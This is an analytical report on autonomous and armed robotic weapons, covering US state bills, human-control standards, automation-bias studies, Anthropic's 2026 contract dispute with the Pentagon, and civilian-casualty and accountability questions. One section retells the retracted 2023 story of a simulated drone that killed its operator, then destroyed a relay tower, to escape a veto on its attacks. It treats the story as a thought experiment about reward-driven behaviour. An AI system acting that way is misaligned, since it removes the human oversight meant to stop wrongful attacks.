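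The penalties look heavy for some of what the bill covers. Someone who mounted pepper spray on a toy robot would face a minimum sentence of 18 months, which a judge could not suspend. But a seller of flamethrower robots might avoid the penalties. The 2025 draft named flamethrowers as weapons and the 2026 version doesn't, so the seller could say the device is designed to clear weeds rather than to hurt people.

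Day defended the bill with two recent cases. Police had arrested a Tennessee man who was preparing to attack an electricity substation with a bomb on a drone, and an Arizona teenager had just received a prison sentence for planning to attack a Pride parade the same way. Both plots were already crimes, so they are stronger evidence of the danger than of a gap in the law. The ban would make the most difference when nobody can prove a plan to hurt anyone, such as when a man posts videos of his armed robot dog.

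The House bill then stalled in a Senate committee, where it remained at the end of August, according to LegiScan's *MA H5444* (2026). But in July the Senate passed its own ban on armed robots as part of another economic development bill, according to The Reading Post's *Senator Lewis and Mass. Senate Pass Major Economic Development Legislation*. Negotiators from the two chambers have to agree on a final text before that ban can become law, and they do not appear to have done so by early December 2026.

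### Other states and federal law

California came closest to enacting a law against armed robots. In 2024 its legislature unanimously passed AB 2681, which would have fined people $100 to $2,000 for making, selling or operating them, according to AGORA's *California AB 2681 (Weapons Robotic Devices 2024)* (2024). The bill would have let officials use armed robots to dispose of explosives but made no general exception for police. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 22 September. A narrower successor, SB 93, would fine people for operating an armed robot. It went to a Senate committee in March 2025 and was still there in spring 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 93* (2025).

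A 2025 New York bill would ban armed robots and drones for civilians, whether a person or software controls them, but exempts police and the military, according to Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*. The exemption avoids the fight that sank the California bill and should make New York's easier to pass, although the Assembly's version had not left committee by March 2026. The exemption also leaves out the cases that most worry civil liberties groups.

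Several states already restrict armed drones. Wisconsin makes it a felony to operate one, and North Dakota has barred its police since 2015 from putting lethal weapons on drones. The North Dakota law does not prohibit less-lethal weapons, so it in effect allows police drones to carry tear gas but not explosives, a distinction that Newsom's argument would support.

Federal law generally bans armed drones, but there seems to be no equivalent ban for robots on the ground. Since 2018 it has been illegal to fly a drone with a dangerous weapon attached unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows it, and violators face a civil penalty of up to $25,000. Police agencies often have exemptions for specific uses, according to DroneXL's *California governor vetoes ban on armed police drones* (2024). Federal controls on machine guns and explosives still apply when those weapons are mounted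 on a robot, but putting a legal rifle on a robot dog probably breaks no federal law. In a state without its own ban, police might be unable to act until the owner threatened or endangered someone.

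## Disputed point: what counts as human control

Whoever set off the explosive on the Dallas police robot in 2016 clearly controlled that attack. Control is less clear when a commander launched the weapon an hour earlier, when a crew has seconds to stop it, or when an operator approves targets as fast as software proposes them. Nearly everyone in these debates promises some kind of human control, so it matters a lot whether people in those positions have any.

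### Judgment or control

The Pentagon's standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is mainly about whether a person made a sound decision to use the weapon. "Meaningful human control" is about whether people can predict and limit what the weapon does and, on stricter readings, stop it.

The Sandpiper, the imaginary Navy drone, searches for enemy boats after jamming cuts its link. Under the American standard, a commander who has properly weighed the classifier's weaknesses, the likely traffic and the length of the search can launch the drone and turn to other work. The Red Cross would also want someone to be able to watch the drone and switch it off. Nobody can do that without a link, so the launch could meet the American standard but not the Red Cross's.

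A decent argument supports the American preference. Manual control doesn't guarantee a good decision, since a pilot can steer a bomb by hand into the wrong building. Firing an artillery shell can be a good decision even though nobody can recall the shell. A strict control standard would seem to allow the pilot's strike but prohibit the gunner's. It would also rule out weapons that keep working through jamming, which is probably the bigger reason the United States objects to it.

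But the comparison with artillery is weaker when a weapon searches for a long time. A ferry can enter the Sandpiper's search area after launch, and someone may need to intervene if the commander's forecast was wrong.

Neither "meaningful human control" nor "appropriate" judgment has an agreed definition, so the Sandpiper could be approved or refused under either phrase, depending on how strictly it is read. The choice of phrase may therefore matter less than who applies it, and the Pentagon reviews American weapons itself.

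### Twenty drones and one operator

Requiring a person to approve every target can leave little time for each decision. If one operator is responsible for 20 drones, and each drone flags a possible target every five minutes, the operator has to make four decisions a minute, with 15 seconds for each.

In 15 seconds, an operator can look at a picture, compare it with the software's label, and glance at a map of friendly troops and protected sites. The operator can't watch a truck long enough to see who gets out, ask another unit what it knows, or seriously estimate how many civilians are in the house next door. The law of war can require all of these checks when feasible.

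In practice, conditions would be worse than the average, because targets don't arrive at even intervals. If the flags come at random, about one minute in nine will bring seven or more, leaving less than nine seconds for each. An operator who needs the full 15 seconds also has no spare time. After a one-minute interruption, four decisions are waiting, and the operator can catch up only by checking less carefully.

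The operator makes 480 decisions in two hours. If the software is right 95% of the time, 24 of its flags are wrong, and the operator has to find them among 456 correct ones.

The obvious remedies are to give the operator fewer drones or to let flags expire if nobody approves them. Both reduce the advantage the military wanted from having so many drones.

### Experiments on trust in software

Automation bias, or trusting the software too much, would lead the operator to miss some of the 24 mistakes. The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting software that is probably right.

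Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of their wings and tails. They then had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each of ten partly obscured pictures. For most pictures, they then saw advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

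After receiving advice from an AI, the people who knew least about AI changed their answer about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology.

That may be true, but these percentages include changes after both good and bad advice, and changing your answer after good advice is sensible. The participants also did little better than chance, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when tossing a coin would have averaged 2.5. Someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice. The experiment is therefore a better measure of deference than of misplaced trust.

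*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) is a more useful follow-up because it tested future officers. It compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education who took the same test in the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could verify the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those where the advice was right, and civilians did so in 9.0%. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

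The cadets also changed their answers more often when told that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested (8.5% of the time) than when told it was still in development (4.6%). The adviser's testing status made almost no difference to the civilians. The cadets' response is encouraging if claims about testing are accurate, but an exaggerated claim could mislead trained officers more than it misleads civilians.

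Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, and conclude that aversion is far more common than bias. The rejection rate looks too high. They counted 516 trials for the cadets, about the number of easier rounds in which cadets received any AI advice (236 cadets, five rounds each, four of nine conditions, or about 524). So the total seems to include cadets who already had the right answer and kept it, which isn't a rejection of the advice.

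If the drone operator passed wrong flags at the cadets' rate, about two of the 24 mistakes would get through in two hours, or about four at the civilians' rate. Even an imperfect check would then prevent most of the wrong attacks, which is an argument for keeping it.

But the cadets had an easier task than the operator would. They gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas the operator sees the software's label first. They judged ten pictures in a survey that took about 12 minutes, and they were not under fire. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite also found that people made more of these errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Operators who rarely see a mistake stop looking for one, so better target recognition could weaken the human check.

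### Crews who could have stopped the attack

The best-known cases of over-trust come from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, where American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the equipment that should have recognized friendly aircraft. People also made mistakes, and the units' established practice was to rely on the automatic settings.

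The Patriot had supervising crews who could intervene, so having such people present was not enough. It also seems unfair to put all the blame on the operators, because an organization that trains its crews to trust the automatic settings has already made much of the decision for them.

Wrongly overruling a machine can be deadlier than wrongly trusting it. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A rule that people must always be able to overrule a machine would not have saved the passengers, because the crew's mistake was to overrule it.

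More human control can therefore increase or reduce errors, depending on whether the person knows something the software doesn't and has time to use it.

### Control by whoever sets the threshold

Newer targeting software moves some of the control to people who never see an individual target. Before 2026, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven software to do targeting work with about 20 people. Kahn and colleagues report that the corps performed comparably to an Iraq war cell that had relied on more than 2,000 staff. Much of the reduction in staff presumably came from clerical work, so the attention given to each target did not necessarily fall by the same proportion, but far fewer people were in a position to notice a mistake.

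In the 2026 war with Iran, Maven reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and American forces struck thousands of targets in a short time. Public accounts of that speed don't include how long anyone spent on each target or how often commanders rejected one.

It is hard to tell from outside how much control people have over a system such as Lavender, the Israeli program that searches databases for suspected fighters in Gaza. Early reports said that officers had only seconds to check each name. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the results reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had agreed to accept. They cite only one newspaper investigation for this, so later evidence may change the account.

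If they are right, the important human decision was where to set the threshold. Suppose the software's confidence scores are accurate and a commander accepts every name that scores 90% or more. One in ten people who score exactly 90% will be the wrong person. The commander has exercised judgment over the list as a whole, possibly without anyone considering each person on it.

### The simulated drone that "killed" its operator

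Human control works only if the weapon obeys when a person forbids an attack. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led AI testing for the US Air Force, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, the drone killed its human operator, who sometimes forbade an attack and so kept it from earning points. After engineers penalized it for killing the operator, he said, it destroyed the tower that relayed the operator's orders.

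The Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the conference, published the story, and news outlets around the world repeated it as a test result. The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton then said he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military.

It makes a fair point as a thought experiment. If a drone earns ten points per site and the operator forbids three attacks out of ten, the drone earns 70 points by obeying and 100 by disobeying. Training that rewards only the points will favor any behavior that gets around the veto, if the simulated drone happens to try it. A penalty for killing the operator blocks only one such behavior.

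The story is not evidence that a drone has done this or is likely to. The simulation would have to let the drone attack its own side, and engineers would have to reward it for destruction alone. The story also has little to do with the image classifiers in most current weapons, which label pictures and don't make plans. The lesson for testers is to treat the veto as part of the weapon and try to make it fail.

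### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the argument over human control became a dispute over a software contract. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always ruled out two uses, "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

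In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. On surveillance, the company argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible.

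Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department, and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

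It is disputed whether Anthropic's limits amounted to a veto. They were written terms that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. It could not see what the military asked Claude, and it could not alter a deployed model or shut it down. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said that Anthropic had wanted officials to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations. But if Michael's account is accurate, it is the Pentagon's best argument, because few people would want a general to have to call a software company during a missile attack, even if the company meant the offer as a concession.

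The two sides also used different terms, which Horowitz and Kahn, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, partly blame for the break. Amodei referred to "fully autonomous weapons" and the Pentagon to "autonomous weapon systems". The Pentagon's term covers a Phalanx gun with a sailor watching it, while Amodei's suggests a weapon with nobody in the loop. The contract language about "warfare" could be broader than either. Because the terms differ in scope, a promise about one doesn't settle what happens with the others.

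None of the terms clearly covers software that only proposes targets, which is the more likely use of a language model. Amodei told Bloomberg in June 2026 that Anthropic didn't know whether Claude had played a part in a deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran. If it had, he said, that use would not have crossed the company's red lines. Anthropic's limits should seem rather narrow to anyone worried about people approving targets too quickly.

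### The lawsuits

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing it and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also noted that on 4 March, after Hegseth had formally designated the company a security risk, Michael emailed Amodei about a contract to say that "we are very close here". Lin accepted that the Pentagon can choose whichever AI supplier it likes.

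The federal appeals court in Washington, however, ruled for the Pentagon on the second law, upholding its designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that balancing the risks of new technology was the defense secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in late November. The Pentagon said in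 September that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in Maven.

Neither ruling settles whether Claude is fit to run a weapon. But at the May hearing, Katsas defended the Pentagon's caution by saying "the model is still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic gives a similar reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons.

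### Should a supplier set the limits?

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, argues against Anthropic on democratic grounds. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but says it can't expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations", because voters can't remove its executives.

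A refusal to sell is a weak veto when the buyer can go elsewhere. Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of Anthropic's break with the Pentagon. Amodei reportedly told staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater". A private veto would be much more worrying if only one company could supply the technology, or if all the suppliers refused together.

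Anthropic's limits on targeting and surveillance also deserve different answers. A manufacturer usually knows best where its product fails, and a warning that Claude is too unreliable to choose targets is like an engine maker's warning not to fly above a certain altitude. The Pentagon could test that claim and prove it wrong. The surveillance limit is partly a claim about what the law ought to forbid. In a democracy that is a question for Congress, and a company that answers it by contract is deciding something legislators have left unsettled.

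A supplier that accepts the phrase "all lawful uses" agrees in advance to whatever the next version of Directive 3000.09 permits.

Companies can also change their own limits. After employees protested against its work on Maven, Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025. OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy in January 2024. Contracts can reasonably cover what a product can't do, but they are a poor place for a country's rules on killing.

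### Evidence that would settle the dispute

If the Pentagon published its review decisions, readers could see what it accepts as "appropriate". A yearly table would be enough if it listed how long each type of weapon may search by itself, whether it may attack after losing its communications link, and whether reviewers demanded changes. If the table showed that reviewers regularly shortened searches or refused weapons, critics would have much less reason to call the standard empty.

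The military could test drone operators under conditions close to combat. Tired crews would handle one, two or four flagged targets a minute amid jamming and radio traffic, and testers would include some targets they knew to be false. The testers would then count the false targets that crews approved and the real ones that crews refused. The worry about rubber-stamping would be much weaker if errors stayed flat up to four flags a minute. If errors rose sharply at two, a promise of human approval for a 20-drone swarm would provide little control, and the rule should cap the number of drones per operator.

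Logs from real operations would show whether the trials were realistic. The controls the Senate committee proposed in June include records of what operators did. The number of overridden recommendations is hard to interpret by itself, because a low number could mean either excellent software or inattentive operators. Investigators would have to review a sample of the approved targets and count how many were wrong. They should also look at the time between each flag and its approval, because operators who approved most targets in three seconds were probably not checking much.

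## Disputed point: whether machines would harm fewer civilians, and who answers for errors

A rule that people must approve each attack protects civilians only if people choose targets better than machines do. Some roboticists expect machines to do better eventually, because soldiers get frightened, tired and angry. Opponents reply that software can't understand what people are doing, and that nobody would answer for the deaths it caused.

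### The humanitarian case

The best-known defender of the idea that machines would harm fewer civilians is Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech whose research the US Army helped to fund. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he argues that war crimes persist for human reasons, such as revenge for dead friends, poor training and pressure to report a high body count. He says a robot would have none of these motives. It would also have no need to protect itself, so it could hold fire when a target is uncertain, while a soldier might shoot first.

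Arkin expects robots to carry better sensors than people have, including radar that works through walls, and to combine information from many sources faster. They might also avoid bending new information to fit what they already believe, as people do under stress. Arkin's example is the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner. He thinks there might be a moral duty to use robots if they ever obeyed the law of war better than soldiers do.

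He claimed less than his supporters sometimes suggest. His laboratory had tested a prototype only in simulation, and he expected success "not soon and not easily", and only in narrow situations. The unsolved problems he listed included recognizing people who are out of the fight, such as those who have surrendered. He supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards.

Arkin's best argument is probably that robots can hold fire, but that benefit comes from keeping soldiers out of danger, which a remote-controlled robot also does. Autonomy adds the absence of emotion, which keeps a drone from panicking but also from feeling pity or refusing an order to kill prisoners.

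The official American version of the case relies partly on the accuracy of automated targeting. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), which diplomats filed in Geneva that April, adds that more accurate weapons can carry smaller warheads. It also gives four other ways in which autonomy could spare civilians:

- Weapons can disarm or destroy themselves if they miss or outlive their purpose.
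- Software can search surveillance video for civilians whom analysts would overlook.
- Planners can estimate the damage from a strike faster and more accurately.
- Machines can reduce the need to shoot back at once. A gun that destroys incoming mortar shells, for instance, gives soldiers time to find out who fired them.

The paper's most striking example is the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which survived hundreds of American bombing missions over seven years until a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. This is good evidence for the value of accurate bombs, but people chose the target. Most of the other examples involve either better aim or software that isn't a weapon. The paper makes a much stronger case for precision than for autonomy, because it doesn't compare civilian casualties with and without machines choosing the targets.

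### Surrender, injury and intent

The law of war protects fighters who surrender or are too badly hurt to fight. A person's legal status can therefore change in a second, with little change in appearance. Even when a classifier correctly detects a rifle, the detection does not show whether the person holding it is a soldier, a farmer guarding his animals or a fighter about to surrender.

Human Rights Watch (2024) made a similar argument about policing. It said a machine could not read the subtle cues that show whether someone is a real threat, and could not calm the situation by talking. It added that people would be less likely to surrender to a machine.

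Experience in Ukraine partly contradicts that last point. The two Russian soldiers who held up a cardboard sign in the Kharkiv region in 2025 surrendered to explosive robots. But those robots had human operators, who could read the sign. An autonomous robot would have needed software that recognized an improvised surrender, which its designers would have had to anticipate.

Software may learn to tell civilians from combatants. The think tank CNAS's *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) argued that it makes little sense to ban weapons because of what technology can't do today, and pointed to self-driving cars that avoid pedestrians. The comparison only partly holds, because a car has to avoid everybody, whoever they are, and pedestrians rarely try to fool it. A weapon that targets people has to identify combatants even when they try to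 look like civilians.

### Why 99% accuracy can be too low

Even a very accurate classifier can flag many civilians if civilians far outnumber fighters. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, 20 are fighters, and a classifier correctly labels 99% of the fighters and 99% of the civilians.

If a targeting system that classifies people correctly 99% of the time assesses 20 fighters and 980 civilians, it will flag about 20 fighters and 10 civilians as fighters. About a third of the people it flags will therefore be civilians.

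The result is very sensitive to the assumptions:

| Fighters among 1,000 people | Accuracy for both groups | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilian share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | 19 | 49 | 72% |
| 20 | 99% | 20 | 10 | 33% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| 200 | 99% | 198 | 8 | 4% |

The same arithmetic would apply to a soldier who was right 99% of the time and judged everyone in a town. But soldiers usually look hardest at people who have given them some reason for suspicion, such as shooting at them, and fighters make up a larger share of that group. A cheap drone that scans everybody lacks this advantage. Its commander could regain some of it by sending the drone only where nearly everyone is a fighter, such as a front-line trench.

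A second check helps a lot if it is independent. If an operator reviewed the 30 flagged people and correctly identified 90% of the fighters and 90% of the civilians, about 18 fighters and one civilian would remain on the list. An operator who over-trusts the software would remove fewer of the civilians.

Narrower targets change the result more reliably. If a stretch of desert contains 20 tanks and 30 trucks, and the classifier is again right 99% of the time, it will flag about 20 tanks per search and, on average, one truck every three or four searches. It would probably be more accurate in practice, because few civilian vehicles look like tanks and few civilian devices transmit like an air-defense radar. Identifying these targets also rarely requires judging anyone's intentions, except when a tank crew tries to surrender.

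An attack can be unlawful even when the weapon identifies its target correctly. A classifier may recognize a tank, but its accuracy doesn't measure the danger to passengers in a bus parked beside it.

### Disguises and unfamiliar conditions

An accuracy figure applies only to conditions like those in which engineers measured it. Paul Scharre, the analyst who testified about Replicator, has described a Pentagon research trial in which engineers spent six days training a robot to detect a squad of Marines walking around it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the robot undetected, and all succeeded. Some somersaulted or used a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree.

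The robot failed to detect people, which is bad for an army but doesn't kill civilians. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson described a more worrying Air Force experiment, with software that had learned to find a single missile seen at an oblique angle. When engineers gave it images of several missiles taken from almost directly above, it was right only about 25% of the time, yet its reported confidence was 90%.

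That result is a problem for Arkin's argument about holding fire. A robot can wait when uncertain only if its confidence falls in unfamiliar conditions, and in this experiment the confidence stayed high. Newer software probably does better on both tests, but the public has no comparable results for weapons now in use.

### Reports from Libya and Ukraine

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) gave the first widely known account of autonomous weapons used against people. It wrote that in 2020, retreating forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by remotely piloted drones "or" autonomous weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2.

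The word "or" leaves it unclear which weapon attacked which convoy. The drone's maker denied that it could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. The panel did not say whether the drone had hurt anyone, as The New York Times' *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021) noted. Elsewhere in its report, the panel counted 17 civilians killed in or near their homes at Qasr Bin Ghashir, but it could not identify the explosive that killed them. To judge how well a weapon spares civilians, investigators would need to know both which weapon was used in an attack and whom it harmed.

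In an account that became public in June 2026, the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that Ukraine had sent ten quadcopters to the front in 2024 in a fully autonomous "Terminator Mode", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*. Piloted drones later found that the victims included "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a heavily contested town, and treats it as unconfirmed.

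Kokhanovskyy said of the drones, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." If so, the test provides no evidence that the drones could tell soldiers from civilians. The people who chose the area had to make that distinction, presumably by choosing one where they expected no civilians.

The best-documented case is a Russian attack on a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian investigators told The New York Times that the drone was autonomous. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) summarizes their reasons. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the group of about six was transmitting. Investigators also found a small Nvidia computer containing unencrypted images of the terrain and code that showed which kinds of target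 the drone had been trained to recognize.

This is fairly strong evidence, although it comes from one side in the war, and the Times did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

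It is less clear that autonomy caused the deaths. Russian operators had chosen the gas station. The software was supposed to pick out a propane tank there, but the drone failed to get around a building and exploded nearby. A pilot might have noticed the people and turned away, or hit the tank and killed more of them. The case does show that aiming at objects instead of people is not enough to protect civilians when the objects are in a city.

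Nobody has published a comparison of civilian casualties from autonomous and human-directed weapons in similar attacks, so there is no such evidence for either Arkin's hope or his critics' fear.

Figures for Lavender, the Israeli program that searches for suspected fighters, are sometimes used in place of missing data on autonomous weapons, but they can't show how such a weapon would perform, because Lavender proposes targets and people order the strikes. Israeli intelligence officials acknowledged an error rate of about 10%, according to the civil society alliance CIVICUS, which also says that Israeli policy early in the war allowed 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter. If both reports are accurate, that policy put far more civilians at risk than the software's mistakes did. In 100 such strikes, about ten would have been aimed at the wrong person, while the policy would have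 allowed at least 1,500 civilian deaths.

### The accountability gap

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow made the classic argument about blame in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an intelligent aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned or misunderstood anything, and it has reasons for killing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. If a person did this, it would be a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should stand trial.

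The programmers may have warned the military that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and if it learns from experience, they can't predict or control everything it does. The commander accepted a risk by sending it, but the more the aircraft chooses for itself, the less fair it is to punish the commander for its choices. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless unless it could suffer. Sparrow compares the aircraft to a child soldier, whom adults don't fully control but who isn't responsible enough to take the blame.

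He thinks a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, because enemies and their families are owed at least that. He therefore concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

The argument assumes a machine that makes choices in a strong sense. Sparrow accepts that existing autonomous weapons are like artillery shells that may go astray, and that their users are responsible for them. An image classifier that mistakes a fishing boat for a warship is much closer to the shell than to the aircraft in his example. He later took a more favorable view of some uses, arguing in *Robots and respect* (2016) that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics have admitted. He still objects to these weapons as disrespectful to the people they target.

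Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) describes a legal problem that doesn't depend on a highly advanced robot. A crime requires an act and a guilty state of mind, and a robot can perform the act but can't have the intent. Programmers and manufacturers may not know the circumstances in which the robot will fight, which makes it hard to prove that they intended an unlawful killing. Commanders answer for a subordinate's crime only if they "knew or should have known" about it and failed to prevent or punish it. The International Business Times quoted the group calling this standard a "high bar" for a robot's actions.

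Defenders of the weapons reply that a robot is a tool and its users remain responsible. Arkin says a human must always bear ultimate responsibility, and he would include scientists and manufacturers among those responsible, as well as commanders. The US government takes a similar view in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), where it describes the main task as ensuring that machines carry out the intentions of commanders and operators.

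In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, the philosophers Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a senior person could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do. This partly answers Sparrow's worry about fairness, since the person volunteered. The arrangement would work better for resignations than for prison sentences, because criminal courts don't normally convict people of crimes they merely agreed to answer for.

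### One unlawful strike under US law

Suppose jamming cuts the link to a Sandpiper, the imaginary Navy drone, and the drone then sinks a fishing boat, killing six people. The manufacturer's test report had warned that the classifier often mistakes fishing boats for attack craft at dusk. A Navy intelligence summary that morning showed a fishing fleet heading for the search area. The commander had both documents but launched at dusk without reading either. The attack was unlawful because the law of war requires attackers to take feasible precautions, and reading both documents was a feasible precaution.

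The commander probably did not commit murder under the federal War Crimes Act, which requires an intentional killing, because the intended target was an enemy boat. The "knew or should have known" rule doesn't fit well either, since a drone isn't a subordinate who can commit a crime. But prosecutors wouldn't need that rule, because a court-martial can convict an officer of neglecting a duty, or of involuntary manslaughter if the carelessness was serious enough. Human Rights Watch's argument seems weakest here, because the commander can be held responsible for personal carelessness without treating the drone's action as a crime.

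Service members can be prosecuted for mistaken attacks but are rarely punished severely. This was so after two attacks in Afghanistan in which people aboard the aircraft made the decisions. In 2002, an American pilot mistakenly bombed Canadian troops, killing four. The Air Force first brought manslaughter charges, but the pilot ended up with a reprimand and a fine. In 2015, an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, killing 42 people. The Pentagon disciplined 16 service members but brought no criminal charges, because it found that the crew had not known it was attacking a hospital.

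The Sandpiper's programmers would almost certainly escape criminal liability because they disclosed the problem and intended no harm. If they had hidden the test results, prosecutors could more easily charge them with defrauding the government than with causing the deaths.

The families would have little chance of winning damages. Human Rights Watch's *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) says that autonomous weapons would violate the right to a remedy. In an American precedent, relatives of passengers on the airliner that the Vincennes shot down sued both the United States and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis combat system. A federal appeals court rejected their claims in 1992 because the law that lets people sue the government excludes claims arising from combat, and the court extended that protection to the companies. The Sandpiper's maker could also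 argue that the Navy had approved the design and knew about its flaw. The government might still pay the families voluntarily, as it agreed in 1996 to pay the families of the airliner's victims.

So the commander could face trial, while the programmers, the manufacturer and the government would probably face no liability. Much of this gap in liability is older than autonomous weapons, and it affected the airliner's victims even though people made the decision in that case.

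In another case, the commander reads everything, the water is clear at launch, and the fishing boat arrives half an hour later. The classifier fails in a way that no test had revealed, and six people die although everyone has behaved reasonably. The attack might not count as unlawful, and probably nobody would be punished.

A human crew that made an honest mistake might also go unpunished, but investigators could ask the crew what they saw and whether their belief was reasonable. With the Sandpiper, nobody held a belief about that boat. Sparrow's moral objection seems strongest in this version, and the problem grows as a commander leaves the drone more time and a larger area. Schiff's bill would require naming one accountable commander for each attack. That would help to establish who had to check what, but it would not make anyone criminally liable for an unforeseeable failure.

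### Measuring harm to civilians

A useful trial would show the same scenes to soldiers, remote operators and targeting software. Most people in the scenes would not be fighters. Some people would be surrendering, lying wounded or carrying tools that look like weapons. Testers would change the season, camera angle and disguises without warning the engineers, then count each group's wrongful shots and missed surrenders. They would also check whether the software's confidence falls when it starts to make mistakes.

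The trial would have to be large. In the invented town, the classifier needed to be right 99.9% of the time to keep civilians to about 5% of the people it flagged. To be 95% sure that its error rate on civilians was below one in 1,000, testers would need to try it on about 3,000 independent examples of civilians and find no mistakes. If the error rate were one in 100, a few hundred examples would probably reveal a mistake.

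Armies would also need to record civilian deaths for each attack, along with the type of target, the surroundings and how much the weapon decided by itself. Raw totals would be misleading, because commanders may use autonomous weapons mainly over empty sea and piloted drones over towns. The records would also need to include attacks that the weapon or its operator called off, since holding fire is central to the humanitarian case.

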